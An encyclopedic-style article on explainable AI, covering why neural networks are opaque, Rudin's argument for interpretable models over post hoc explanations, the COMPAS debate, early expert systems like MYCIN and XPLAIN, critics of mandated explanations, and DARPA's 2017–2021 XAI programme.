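# Explainable AI programmes and whether opaque systems can be designed to be explainable

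## What makes a model opaque, and two ways to explain it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of AI research that tries to give people a usable account of why a system produced its output. Banks, courts and hospitals act on the outputs of systems whose workings their staff cannot follow, and researchers disagree about the remedy. Some want developers to build systems that people can understand from the start. Others train the system first and explain it afterwards with a separate method. Sceptics doubt that anyone can explain the largest systems at all. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded a programme on the problem from 2017 to 2021.

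The systems in dispute are mostly learned models, which are formulas whose adjustable numbers a computer sets by working through examples. Given records of 50,000 old loans and who repaid them, the computer adjusts the numbers until the formula does reasonably well at separating borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted, without a programmer specifying what makes a good borrower.

In a neural network, the kind of learned model behind chatbots and image recognisers, the adjustable numbers are mostly weights, and they sit in layers of small units called neurons. Suppose one neuron in a lending network has two inputs, the applicant's income in tens of thousands and the number of missed payments. It multiplies the income by 0.5 and the missed payments by −1.2, then adds the results and a constant of 0.1. For someone who earns 34,000 and has missed one payment, that gives 1.7 − 1.2 + 0.1 =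 0.6. The neuron passes the sum on if it is above zero and otherwise passes on zero. The other neurons in the layer do the same with different weights, the next layer takes all their outputs as its inputs, and the last layer produces a single number that the bank treats as the chance of repayment. During training, the computer repeatedly compares that number with whether the borrower repaid and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

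Anyone who has the file can print out every weight, but they will learn very little from it about why the model behaves as it does. The effect of a weight depends on the other inputs. For the applicant above, the −1.2 works as a penalty for missed payments. But for someone who earns 20,000 and has missed one payment, the sum is −0.1, so the neuron passes on zero, and a second or third missed payment doesn't change its output. The effect also depends on the next layer, where the neuron's output may count against the applicant. A patient person can work this out for two inputs, but large language models have billions of weights. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, describes how and why general-purpose models behave in certain ways as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

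Researchers now disagree about how tangled neural networks really are. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire who had long been pessimistic about reading networks in detail, argued in October 2026 that researchers had been misreading them. His example was a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to both cats and cars. The neuron had seemed to show that networks were hopelessly tangled, but he now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put researchers' understanding of the best models' inner workings below 0.01%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the claim, according to IBTimes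 UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Even if Cammarata is right about most neurons, researchers who could name each one would still have to work out how thousands of them combine in one answer.

### Complexity and secrecy

A model can be opaque because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it private. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls both kinds "black boxes". Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives COMPAS as an example of the private kind. US courts use this commercial tool in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Outsiders have worked out that it uses more than 130 factors and that the seriousness of the current crime is not one of them, but some judges may not know this.

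Disclosure would greatly help a court understand a secret model of modest size, but it would help much less with a large neural network, because the court would receive a very long list of numbers. Commercial language models are often both secret and hard to interpret, since the company withholds the weights and could not explain them to a judge even if it released them.

### One loan decision, explained twice

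A model is interpretable when its designer has constrained its form so that people can follow how it reaches its output. Rudin thinks no single definition of interpretability can cover every field. For tables of data, the constraint is often sparsity, meaning the model uses few variables, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Elsewhere, the designer may require that the output only ever rise as some input rises, or have the model compare each new case with old ones. A model has built-in interpretability when its design or training gives it this kind of readable structure and it uses that structure to compute the answer.

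A lender could build one as a points score. Say an applicant gets 2 points for an income above 30,000, 2 for more than three years in the same job and 1 for owning a home, and loses 3 for a missed payment in the past year. The lender approves anyone with 3 points or more. An applicant who earns 34,000, has held her job for five years, rents her flat and missed one payment gets 2 + 2 + 0 − 3 = 1, and the lender refuses her. She can see that the missed payment led to the refusal, because she would have had 4 points without it. She can also check the sum, and complain if the missed payment was the bank's mistake.

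Now suppose the lender uses a neural network with forty inputs instead. An analyst produces a post hoc explanation, an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method supplies after training. One common form is a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the outputs of the opaque one. The analyst's surrogate is a single rule that refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past year and approves everyone else. It agrees with the network on 90 of 100 applicants.

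The rule agrees with the network on 90 per cent of applicants, but it does worse on those the network refuses. Of the 100 applicants, the network refuses 30. The rule refuses 28, of whom the network refuses 24 and approves 4. The rule would approve the other 6 people the network refuses, so one refused applicant in five gets no reason from the explanation, or gets a wrong one. The explanation may also be wrong for the 24 whom both refuse. The network may have refused them for running an overdraft at the end of each month, a habit that happens to go with missed payments. The rule would then predict the refusals correctly but give the wrong reason for them, and an applicant who cleared her arrears and kept her overdraft would be refused again.

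In both cases the surrogate lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Agreement on outputs is fairly weak evidence of faithfulness. In a real dispute over COMPAS, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data, without using race itself. The linear model could match the scores closely whether or not COMPAS uses race. The points score does not have this problem, because its explanation and its computation are the same sum.

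Saliency maps are another kind of post hoc explanation, used for images. They show which parts of an input most affected the output. A map may show that a network's label for a photograph of a dog depended mainly on the dog's face. Rudin objects that a map gives no information about how the network used the parts it highlights. She prints the maps for two possible labels of a single photograph, Siberian husky and transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. Developers who publish only the map for the correct label miss this similarity.

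Researchers in the field use its terms inconsistently. Rudin uses "interpretable" for models that people can read directly and "explainable" for opaque models paired with a second model, and she would prefer to call most of those second models summaries of predictions rather than explanations. But in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha list interpretable models as one strategy for achieving explainable AI. DARPA defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. This definition concerns what the user understands, so either a points score or a surrogate might satisfy it.

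### The same choice in the 1970s

The choice between building reasons into a system and reconstructing them later predates today's learned models. It arose with expert systems, which gave specialist advice by applying if-then rules that people had written. A Stanford team developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify the organism causing a case of meningitis, it searched for rules with conclusions about organisms, tried to establish whether each rule's conditions held, and prompted the physician for information it couldn't get any other way.

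A physician who wondered why MYCIN had asked a question could type WHY, and MYCIN would print the rule it was applying and the goal that the rule served. Typing WHY again moved one step up the chain of goals, and HOW moved down it. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes how the facility started as a debugging aid. One member of the team added a command that printed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the others saw that a physician might want it in English. In a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a computer consultant. MYCIN's explanations were faithful because they showed the rule the program was actually using.

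William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, tried to turn MYCIN into a teacher of medical students and found that faithfully replaying its rules was not enough. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) discusses a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule includes neither fact, and MYCIN could give correct advice without them. A student who typed WHY could therefore see the rule and the goal above it without learning the reason for the rule. Physicians very often could not explain why rules they believed and followed were correct, or produced reasons so slowly and tentatively that Clancey doubted they had ever reasoned that way.

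Other reasons were implicit in the order of a rule's conditions. One rule suggested a particular bacterium if the patient had meningitis, the meningitis was bacterial, the patient was over 17 and the patient was an alcoholic. The first two conditions go from the general disease to the specific one, which is a diagnostic strategy. The age condition comes before the last one so that the program will not ask whether a small child is an alcoholic. MYCIN contained no statement of either point, or of the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

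Clancey and Letsinger (1981), in *NEOMYCIN*, took the rules apart and described a rebuilt system that stores the diagnostic strategy, the hierarchy of diseases, the causal links and common-sense facts about the world separately. The strategy became a set of higher-level rules, 74 at one count, none of which mentioned medicine. When a user asked the reason for a question about a recent hospital stay, NEOMYCIN could print that it was rounding out the diagnosis by looking generally into the patient's past medical history. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, found that this worked only where the whole procedure was stated explicitly. They had to rewrite two of MYCIN's functions as rules because steps hidden in ordinary code could not be explained properly. They also left the justification of the higher-level rules for future work,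 so a user could learn the plan behind a question but not why the plan was good.

William Swartout at MIT tried to make programs justify their advice, working with one that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The older version of the program could translate its own code into English, and would report that it had set a reduction factor to 0.75 because the patient's calcium was high. It could not explain why high calcium called for a lower dose. A program can run without the reasons its programmer needed to write it. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* compares this to a cook making a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.

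In 1981 Swartout therefore had a computer write the program and record how it did so. His system, XPLAIN, started from facts about the heart, such as that high calcium and digitalis each make it more prone to a dangerous rhythm, and from general principles of treatment, such as lowering a drug's dose if the patient has a finding that makes its harmful effects worse. An automatic programmer began with the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller and smaller goals. Wherever a principle matched the facts, it wrote the corresponding step, and it saved the whole tree of goals. A physician who asked why the program needed a potassium reading was then told that low potassium and digitalis both push the heart towards the same dangerous rhythm, so the program lowers the dose when potassium is low. XPLAIN covered only three such risk factors and only the major portions of the older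 program, and Swartout set aside several hard problems in automatic programming to build it.

These systems are good evidence that a person can read every line of a program and still not know why it is right. The same is true of the points score. The lender can show that a missed payment lowers the score by 3 points, but if a computer chose the 3 by fitting old loans, the only recorded justification is that 3 fitted those loans. Much like the medical student with the tetracycline rule, the applicant can see the rule but not the reason for it. Interpretable models give people MYCIN's kind of explanation, and someone who understands lending has to do further work to produce XPLAIN's kind.

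They are much weaker evidence that developers of neural networks could do what Swartout did. He could start from the physiology of the heart and had people who knew it. Training a network also leaves a record, but it consists of many small changes to the weights, each made because it reduced the error. It contains no reasons that a physician or a borrower would want, and there is no author to interview. The developer can either force the model to compute its answer through steps that people recognise, or look for reasons afterwards with nothing authoritative to check them against.

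Clancey came to doubt that even MYCIN's rules had one true set of reasons behind them. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey calls the justifications design rationales, records of what was wrong with an earlier version and why someone changed it, and no longer treats them as proof that a rule is correct. (He later joined the psychology group of the DARPA programme, according to his page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*.) With learned models, the reasons may also make no sense to people even once they are found. Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computer solutions that physicists cannot understand, though he thinks other tools might break them into manageable pieces. One mildly encouraging result comes from Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who had chess grandmasters study ideas from the chess program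 AlphaZero by solving puzzles, with no verbal explanation. Their puzzle-solving improved, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). Their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, but it is hard to judge how completely.

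## The argument for building explanation in, and the replies

The best-known case for readable models comes from Rudin, who limits it mainly to high-stakes decisions, such as bail, parole and medical treatment, and to models that somebody has to troubleshoot. Even in those settings she sees a use for opaque models while an analyst is still exploring the data, for instance to find out what accuracy is possible. Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

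1. An explanation that a separate method produces after training cannot match an opaque model everywhere.
2. Even where it does match, it often leaves out what a person needs to know.
3. An interpretable model need not be less accurate than an opaque one.
4. People find it hard to combine an opaque model with information the model lacks, and a complicated model gives them more chances to make mistakes.
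5. So people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If it is true of some decision, a court or hospital loses no accuracy by choosing the interpretable model, and even small faults in post hoc explanations are a reason to choose it. If it is false, someone has to weigh the drawbacks of opacity described in the other premises against better predictions. Interpretable models also take more computing and expert time to build. Rudin thinks this is worthwhile when the alternative is using a flawed model to decide who goes to prison.

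### What an imperfect explanation is good for

Rudin supports premise 1 by arguing that if an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. She adds that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and users cannot tell which tenth, they can trust neither the explanations nor the model.

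The first step seems right for a surrogate meant to copy the whole model, but the second goes too far. A lender with both a neural network and a surrogate rule can run both on every applicant. If the network rejects someone the rule would approve, the lender can see the mismatch and knows not to give the rule as the reason. Cases like the overdraft, where both reject the applicant but on different grounds, are harder.

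An explanation can also be incomplete without being wrong. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would reverse the output. The lender can test it by reducing the debt figure by $1,000 and running the model again. If the model approves her, the explanation is true, even if it explains little else about the model.

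Rudin also objects that a lender giving a counterfactual explanation doesn't know which change would be easiest for the applicant. She might have qualified by cutting her debt by $5,000 and raising her savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. Which is easier depends on her circumstances, and those may change while she is trying to follow the advice. This is a good reason to doubt that one counterfactual is enough for her, but it does not make that counterfactual unreliable.

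So a partial explanation can be trustworthy if the question is narrow and somebody can check the answer against the model. One of Rudin's own examples supports this. John Zech and colleagues noticed that their neural network for X-rays was responding to the word "portable" in the images, which describes the X-ray equipment, not the patient's lungs. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. Although a saliency map can't show a radiologist what the network does with a patch of lung (premise 2), it may well show that the network depends on a corner of the image that contains no lung.

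Even narrow explanations call for caution. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that a saliency map describes the model only around one input, and that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. Developers can also end up optimising explanations to please people. Lipton describes a project in which researchers trained a second model to put a game-playing system's strategy into words by imitating human players' explanations. Its explanations could sound plausible without describing how the system chose its moves. Lipton compares this to college admissions, where officers may cite "leadership" or "originality" to explain decisions that in fact reflect racial discrimination.

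### ProPublica's surrogate for COMPAS

Outsiders could not run the COMPAS model to check their explanation of it. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that a wrong assumption about age led ProPublica to find that the scores depended on race.

Suppose a risk score falls steeply between the ages of 18 and 30 and then levels off. An analyst who fits a straight line to it will get predictions that are too low for the youngest defendants. If a larger share of black defendants than white defendants are very young, the fitted model can reduce its errors by adding points for being black, even though the score has no term for race.

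Rudin and her co-authors used records from Broward County, Florida, to find how COMPAS treats age. According to the documentation, only a higher current age and a higher age at first arrest lower the score. The lowest score at any age should therefore belong to someone who has just been arrested for the first time and whose other answers are all the least risky ones. If the documented formula were right, these lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age, but they formed a curve. After the researchers subtracted this curve from the scores, the remainder did not necessarily depend on race, except through age and criminal history.

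Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description for practitioners and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker answer in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that the guide prints an equation, which a reporter could easily take literally. The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp had already attacked ProPublica's analysis on other grounds, concluding in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that it rested on faulty statistics and failed to show that COMPAS is racially biased.

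The reconstruction depends on assumptions that only the company could verify, and finding that a score does not necessarily depend on race is weaker than finding that it doesn't. That finding is still enough to undermine ProPublica's inference. The case is much weaker evidence against explaining neural networks, because Rudin believes COMPAS would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The main obstacle was secrecy, since anyone with access to the formula could have checked whether it included race.

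Publishing the formula would not have ended the argument over fairness either. Rudin and colleagues show that a model that uses only the defendant's age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova objected that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to find in a simple model than in an opaque one. Rudin and colleagues reply that in many real cases it would be much easier, and they doubt ProPublica would have written its article about a score that everyone knew was a simple function of age and criminal history.

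### Judges, outside knowledge and typing errors

Judges often know things that are missing from the database, such as that a defendant has joined a drug-treatment programme. If a judge can see how many points a defendant gets for his age and his past arrests, she can try to weigh the treatment on the same scale. COMPAS gives her only a number from 1 to 10.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of COMPAS in *Loomis* (2016), stressing that the score was advisory and that judges could discount it. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett pointed out the irony that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. Rudin and colleagues argue that a judge can either ignore the score and go back to her own discretion, which nobody can inspect, or follow it and let a secret formula determine the decision.

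The company could remove some of this trouble just by listing its inputs. A judge who learns that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime can consider it separately without knowing the weights. A readable score also cannot show her how much a treatment programme lowers the risk if the database has no record of such programmes. It does add a sense of scale and some protection against counting the same fact twice.

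The other half of premise 4 is about mistakes in data entry. Rudin supposes that COMPAS needs 130 answers and that staff mistype 1 per cent of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 130 are right is 0.99^130, or about 0.27, so about 73 per cent of questionnaires would contain at least one error.

The 1 per cent error rate is an assumption, and 130 is probably the wrong number of inputs. In 2018 the company, by then renamed equivant, said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has six inputs and that most of the 137 items on the questionnaire assess needs. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the score for violent crime uses at most 26 of the items. The two counts may differ because the two sides define an input differently. The published formula for the violent score combines two ages with three subscales, which draw on 9, 12 and 5 answers.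 People mistype answers rather than subscales, so 26 is the better number for this calculation, and it gives a chance of at least one error of 1 − 0.99^26, or about 23 per cent. With six inputs the chance is about 6 per cent, and with a rule that needs only age, sex and past offences it is about 3 per cent.

Fewer inputs still mean fewer errors, but the advantage is much smaller than 73 per cent suggests. Many errors won't change the final decision, though some have. Rudin and colleagues cite people who received wrong COMPAS scores because of wrong criminal records and had no way to correct them after the decision. They also cite an error in a transparent scoring system that led to the release of a man who committed a murder while on bail. A readable formula lets people catch a bad entry, but only if someone redoes the sum.

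### What counts as interpretable

Lipton's main objection is that researchers call models interpretable without agreeing on what the word means. It can mean that a person could work through the whole model in a reasonable time, which Lipton calls simulatability. It can mean decomposability, where each input, weight and step has a plain meaning. It can also describe the training procedure, for example when there is a proof that training always settles on a single solution. A linear model with 10,000 inputs can come with such a proof and still be too large for a person to work through. A very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

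Even a weight on a plainly named feature can mislead. A linear model may link vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who reads only the weight for vaccination could therefore draw opposite conclusions from two slightly different models.

Rudin has a partial answer to the problem of size. A lender might refuse anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as having a recent delinquency together with a high share of delinquent accounts. Nobody could keep the whole list in mind, but a refused applicant needs to see only one condition that she met. That condition is a complete and true reason for the refusal, because nothing else in her record could have changed the result. To justify an approval, however, the lender would have to show that none of the conditions applied.

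Lipton's objection still makes premise 3 hard to test. Rudin describes a spectrum from models in which people understand how all the variables work together to models with only a light constraint, such as requiring the output to rise as one variable rises. The looser the definition, the easier it is to find an accurate model that meets it, and the less that model may help a defendant. Anyone comparing accuracy needs to state which kind of interpretability the developer achieved and who could use it.

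### Why a readable model might be as accurate

Many researchers assume that accuracy and interpretability trade off, and Rudin criticises DARPA for publishing a graph of that trade-off with no data behind it. She explains why accurate, readable models might be common by using the Rashomon set, which is all the models of a given class that fit the data almost equally well. A finite dataset can't single out one best model. If a large and varied collection of models fits about equally well, it probably includes a simple one.

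Rudin offers this as a reason to expect accurate simple models, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for any particular problem. On many datasets, quite different algorithms perform about equally well, which suggests that the set of accurate models is often large. A developer can't assume that it is large for a new problem, though, and even if an accurate simple model exists, it may be very hard to find. Rudin makes the claim most firmly for data that already come in meaningful columns. For images, she argues only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

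Interpreting a model can also help improve the next version. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. Changing the algorithm made little difference on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by interpreting its results, finding faults in the data and reprocessing it. A contest on a fixed dataset doesn't measure this benefit, though an analyst might also find some data faults with a good post hoc tool.

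Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, accept that interpretable models sometimes perform as well as opaque ones, and that people then prefer them for their transparency. But they call always restricting developers to such models "often a severe limitation". They would rather treat any model as a black box and explain its predictions from outside, leaving developers free to choose the model. Their method, LIME, fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single case. Lipton adds that some arguments against opaque models seem to rule out any system that could outperform people at complex tasks, and that using simple models to win doctors' trust today could conflict with improving health care later.

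### The case against requiring explanations

The philosopher Alex London thinks medicine shows why regulators should care more about results than explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was false. London would have regulators approve each AI system for specific tasks on which its developers have demonstrated its accuracy, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions.

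The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug trial measures what happens when doctors give the drug, whereas developers often test a predictive model by comparing its outputs with old records. In one well-known case, a model trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care most urgently, it would have given those patients lower priority. Testing the model against the old records would not have revealed this problem. Someone reading the model could have noticed that asthma lowered the predicted risk and asked why.

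London replies that the model was right about the risk of death under standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different task. He therefore wants trials of systems in actual use. Such trials would probably catch the asthma problem, but only if the hospital realised that deciding whom to treat was a new task and paid for a new trial. London also worries that readable associations tempt people to treat them as causes. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the medical debate, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation.

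Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2018 that it would be a disaster if regulators insisted on explanations of how AI systems work, since people can't explain how they do most things either. He is not against regulation in general. The Daily Beast's *Godfather of AI Sounds Alarm on Trump’s Crazy Tech Strategy* reports that he called President Trump's choice not to regulate AI "crazy". In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he gives the example of a person halfway through a sentence, who has no idea why the next word came to mind and can only make up a story afterwards that is probably partly true. This example fits quick, practised skills well, but it fits a court judgment less well, because the losing side wants reasons it can challenge on appeal and has no use for an account of what happened in the judge's brain.

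In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that even those reasons reveal less than they seem to. Judges may settle on an outcome first and search for a precedent afterwards, and higher courts rarely overturn judges' findings on whether a witness was credible. People also accept very weak reasons. In a 1978 experiment, people queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let someone push in if that person added "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

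Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they object to demanding more from machines than from people when the stakes are the same. For example, an insurer's system could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than a tenth of her driving at night. They think people normally give one another this kind of reason. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Rudin considers insufficient for high-stakes decisions.

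Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, presents Zerilli and colleagues' argument as two premises and rejects it. The first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise looks doubtful even if the first is true. Developers can redesign a model but not a judge, so the limits of human self-knowledge are a poor reason to accept the same limits in software. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard and specify two kinds of situation in which they think algorithms should meet the higher standard. Zerilli and colleagues themselves would probably allow a stricter standard for AI that became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

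Rudin and colleagues call the human decision maker a black box too, and they defend risk scores on the ground that judges without data are more biased and less consistent. Their case for readable models mostly compares one score with another, rather than a score with a judge. If the readable score is as accurate as the opaque one, choosing it causes no extra deaths and holds no one to an impossible standard, so the objections from London, Hinton and Zerilli are much weaker. Those objections are still strong wherever the opaque model is clearly better.

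### Who profits from opacity

Courts pay for COMPAS, a secret score, although Rudin reports that a free list of three rules, produced by an algorithm called CORELS, predicts rearrest about as well. Her explanation is that companies can't make much money from a simple public formula. Sellers also have a reason to complicate a secret formula, since outsiders could easily reconstruct a very simple one. COMPAS has remained in demand, and a recent study, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, examines its use at a jail in New Mexico.

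The companies that profit also don't suffer the consequences of individual mistakes. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a wrong entry in the data used to calculate a score, while the firm that designed the score loses nothing. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used a secret model from the company BreezoMeter that rated the air as good for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out why. Rudin compares these incentives to those of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

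Defenders of secrecy argue that it stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score would reward only real improvement, so people could raise their credit scores only by becoming better borrowers. Existing credit scores don't meet this standard. According to Lipton, the credit-scoring company FICO chose a simple type of model partly for its interpretability, yet borrowers can still raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits, which doesn't improve their ability to repay. Publishing a score doesn't ensure that it is well designed, and it makes a badly designed score easier to exploit.

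Secrecy also lets companies profit from their investment in research. Rudin proposes instead that the developer be paid a lump sum and the model released to the public, and she expects academics and charities to take on such work. That seems realistic for short formulas used in bail decisions. It is less clear who would pay for large medical systems on these terms, and Rudin accepts that her rules could drive companies away if governments applied them too broadly.

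She proposes two such rules. The stronger one would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. To apply the stronger rule, somebody would have to define equal performance, and the rule would allow an opaque model that was only slightly better. The weaker rule doesn't settle how much accuracy a court should give up for a formula it can read, but it would at least make developers try interpretable methods and publish the results.

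Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts: how often, and on what kinds of data, an interpretable model matches the best opaque one, and whether anyone can check a post hoc explanation well enough to rely on it for the question they asked. It also matters whether judges and doctors who can read a model catch its mistakes or just trust it more. Rudin's evidence is thinnest for images and language, where the data don't come as a short table of meaningful columns, so developers would have to build the readable structure into the network itself.

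## The DARPA Explainable AI programme, 2015 to 2021

DARPA began planning its Explainable AI programme in 2015. Three years earlier a neural network had beaten its rivals in the ImageNet image-recognition contest, and researchers were turning to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The Department of Defense expected to use such networks in intelligence work and autonomous vehicles, and its staff would have to judge when to rely on them. DARPA spent a year surveying researchers and comparing strategies before it invited proposals in August 2016, according to a 2021 retrospective by the programme's managers in *Applied AI Letters*.

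DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes two people the agency wanted to help. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from an algorithm that searches large collections of video and other data. She has to choose which recommendations to pursue, and many are false alarms. A test operator tries out a new autonomous vehicle and decides which missions to give it. DARPA wanted both to be able to find out why the system did one thing and not another, when it tends to fail, and when to trust it. It also hoped that users could correct the system's mistakes, but thought this was beyond most machine learning of the time.

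Work started in May 2017. Eleven teams built systems, and DARPA wanted each to combine specialists in machine learning with specialists in how people use computers. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. In the first phase, planned for 18 months, the teams would demonstrate their systems on problems they had chosen. In the second, planned for 30 months, they would work on common problems set by the evaluator. David Gunning, who created the programme, managed it until 2019, when Matt Turek took over.

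DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018) lists $11.1 million for the programme in fiscal 2017. The exhibit published a year later (2019) lists $17.4 million for fiscal 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26 million for 2020. The total is about $47 million for the first three fiscal years, and about $73 million for four if Congress granted the 2020 request in full. Neither document gives a figure for fiscal 2021, when the programme ended.

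Individual teams got a few million dollars each. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, slides for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) expected 8 to 12 development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each. Charles River Analytics, a company that led one of the teams, put its contract at close to $8 million over four years, the top of that range. The psychological work was cheaper. Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017) reports $808,450 over four years for one member of the IHMC team.

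### Three strategies

DARPA described three strategies, which it called interpretable models, model induction and deep explanation. Interpretable models, the kind Rudin recommends, have their explanations built in. Model induction produces surrogates by experimenting on a finished model from outside, as in DARPA's example, LIME.

Deep explanation is harder to classify because it covers any change to a neural network, or to its training, that makes its behaviour easier to explain. A developer might build interpretability in by arranging the network so that some of its parts stand for things people can name, and so that it computes its answer from those parts. But DARPA also suggested training a second network to write explanations, much as networks write captions for photographs, without anyone working out what the first network's features mean. Such an explanation is post hoc, even if the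 developer planned it from the start.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress update (Gunning, 2017), gives the example of a sentence identifying a downy woodpecker by its black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown. This would help a birdwatcher check the answer, but it may be wrong about how the network reached it. The network could have recognised the bird from the tree trunk behind it. If the explanation comes from a second network trained on people's descriptions of woodpeckers, it will probably mention the red spot either way. To find out whether the spot mattered, someone has to paint it out of the image and see whether the label changes.

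Gunning listed six of the eleven teams under deep explanation. In an interview for TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), he said that deep learning had by then displaced almost everything else. The table below sorts the teams by where their explanations came from, judging by the descriptions Gunning and Aha gave in 2019.

| Team | System | Where the explanation came from |
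|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Networks that drive, play games and answer questions about images | Partly the network's structure, partly extra networks |
| Charles River Analytics | Causal models of trained networks | Experiments on the finished network |
| UCLA | Graphs that break a scene into parts, events and causes | Mostly the model's structure |
| Oregon State | Game-playing programs with learned decisions | Partly the program, partly extra networks |
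| PARC | Controller for a simulated drone | Readable policies matched to the learned ones |
| Carnegie Mellon | Agents that learn by trial and error | Both readable policies and accounts of opaque ones |
| SRI International | Networks that answer questions about images and films | Attention within the network, plus retrieved evidence |
| Raytheon BBN | Networks that answer questions about images | Neurons matched to concepts |
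| UT Dallas | Tractable probabilistic logic models | The model's structure |
| Texas A&M | Simple models that mimic deep networks | Mostly surrogates |
| Rutgers | A method for choosing training examples | Examples that best represent the model's inference |

Most of the teams combined a structure that people could read with components that they couldn't, then added a post hoc method to explain the unreadable components.

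### How the systems worked

The Berkeley team worked on a car that could explain its driving, drawing on a network by Jinkyu Kim and John Canny that uses attention to steer from camera images. The network gives each region of the image a weight and bases its steering mainly on the regions with large weights. Laid over the image, the weights form a map that might be bright over the car in front. Because the network uses these weights to compute the steering, the map is closer to the computation than an ordinary saliency map. It still shows only which regions received large weights. To test whether a bright region affected the steering, a developer can mask it and see whether the steering changes.

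The team trained additional networks to produce explanations in words. One of its datasets, BDD-X, pairs driving videos with people's written accounts of what the driver did and why. A network trained on these explanations of human driving may well produce "because the light is red" at a junction, whether or not the steering network used the light.

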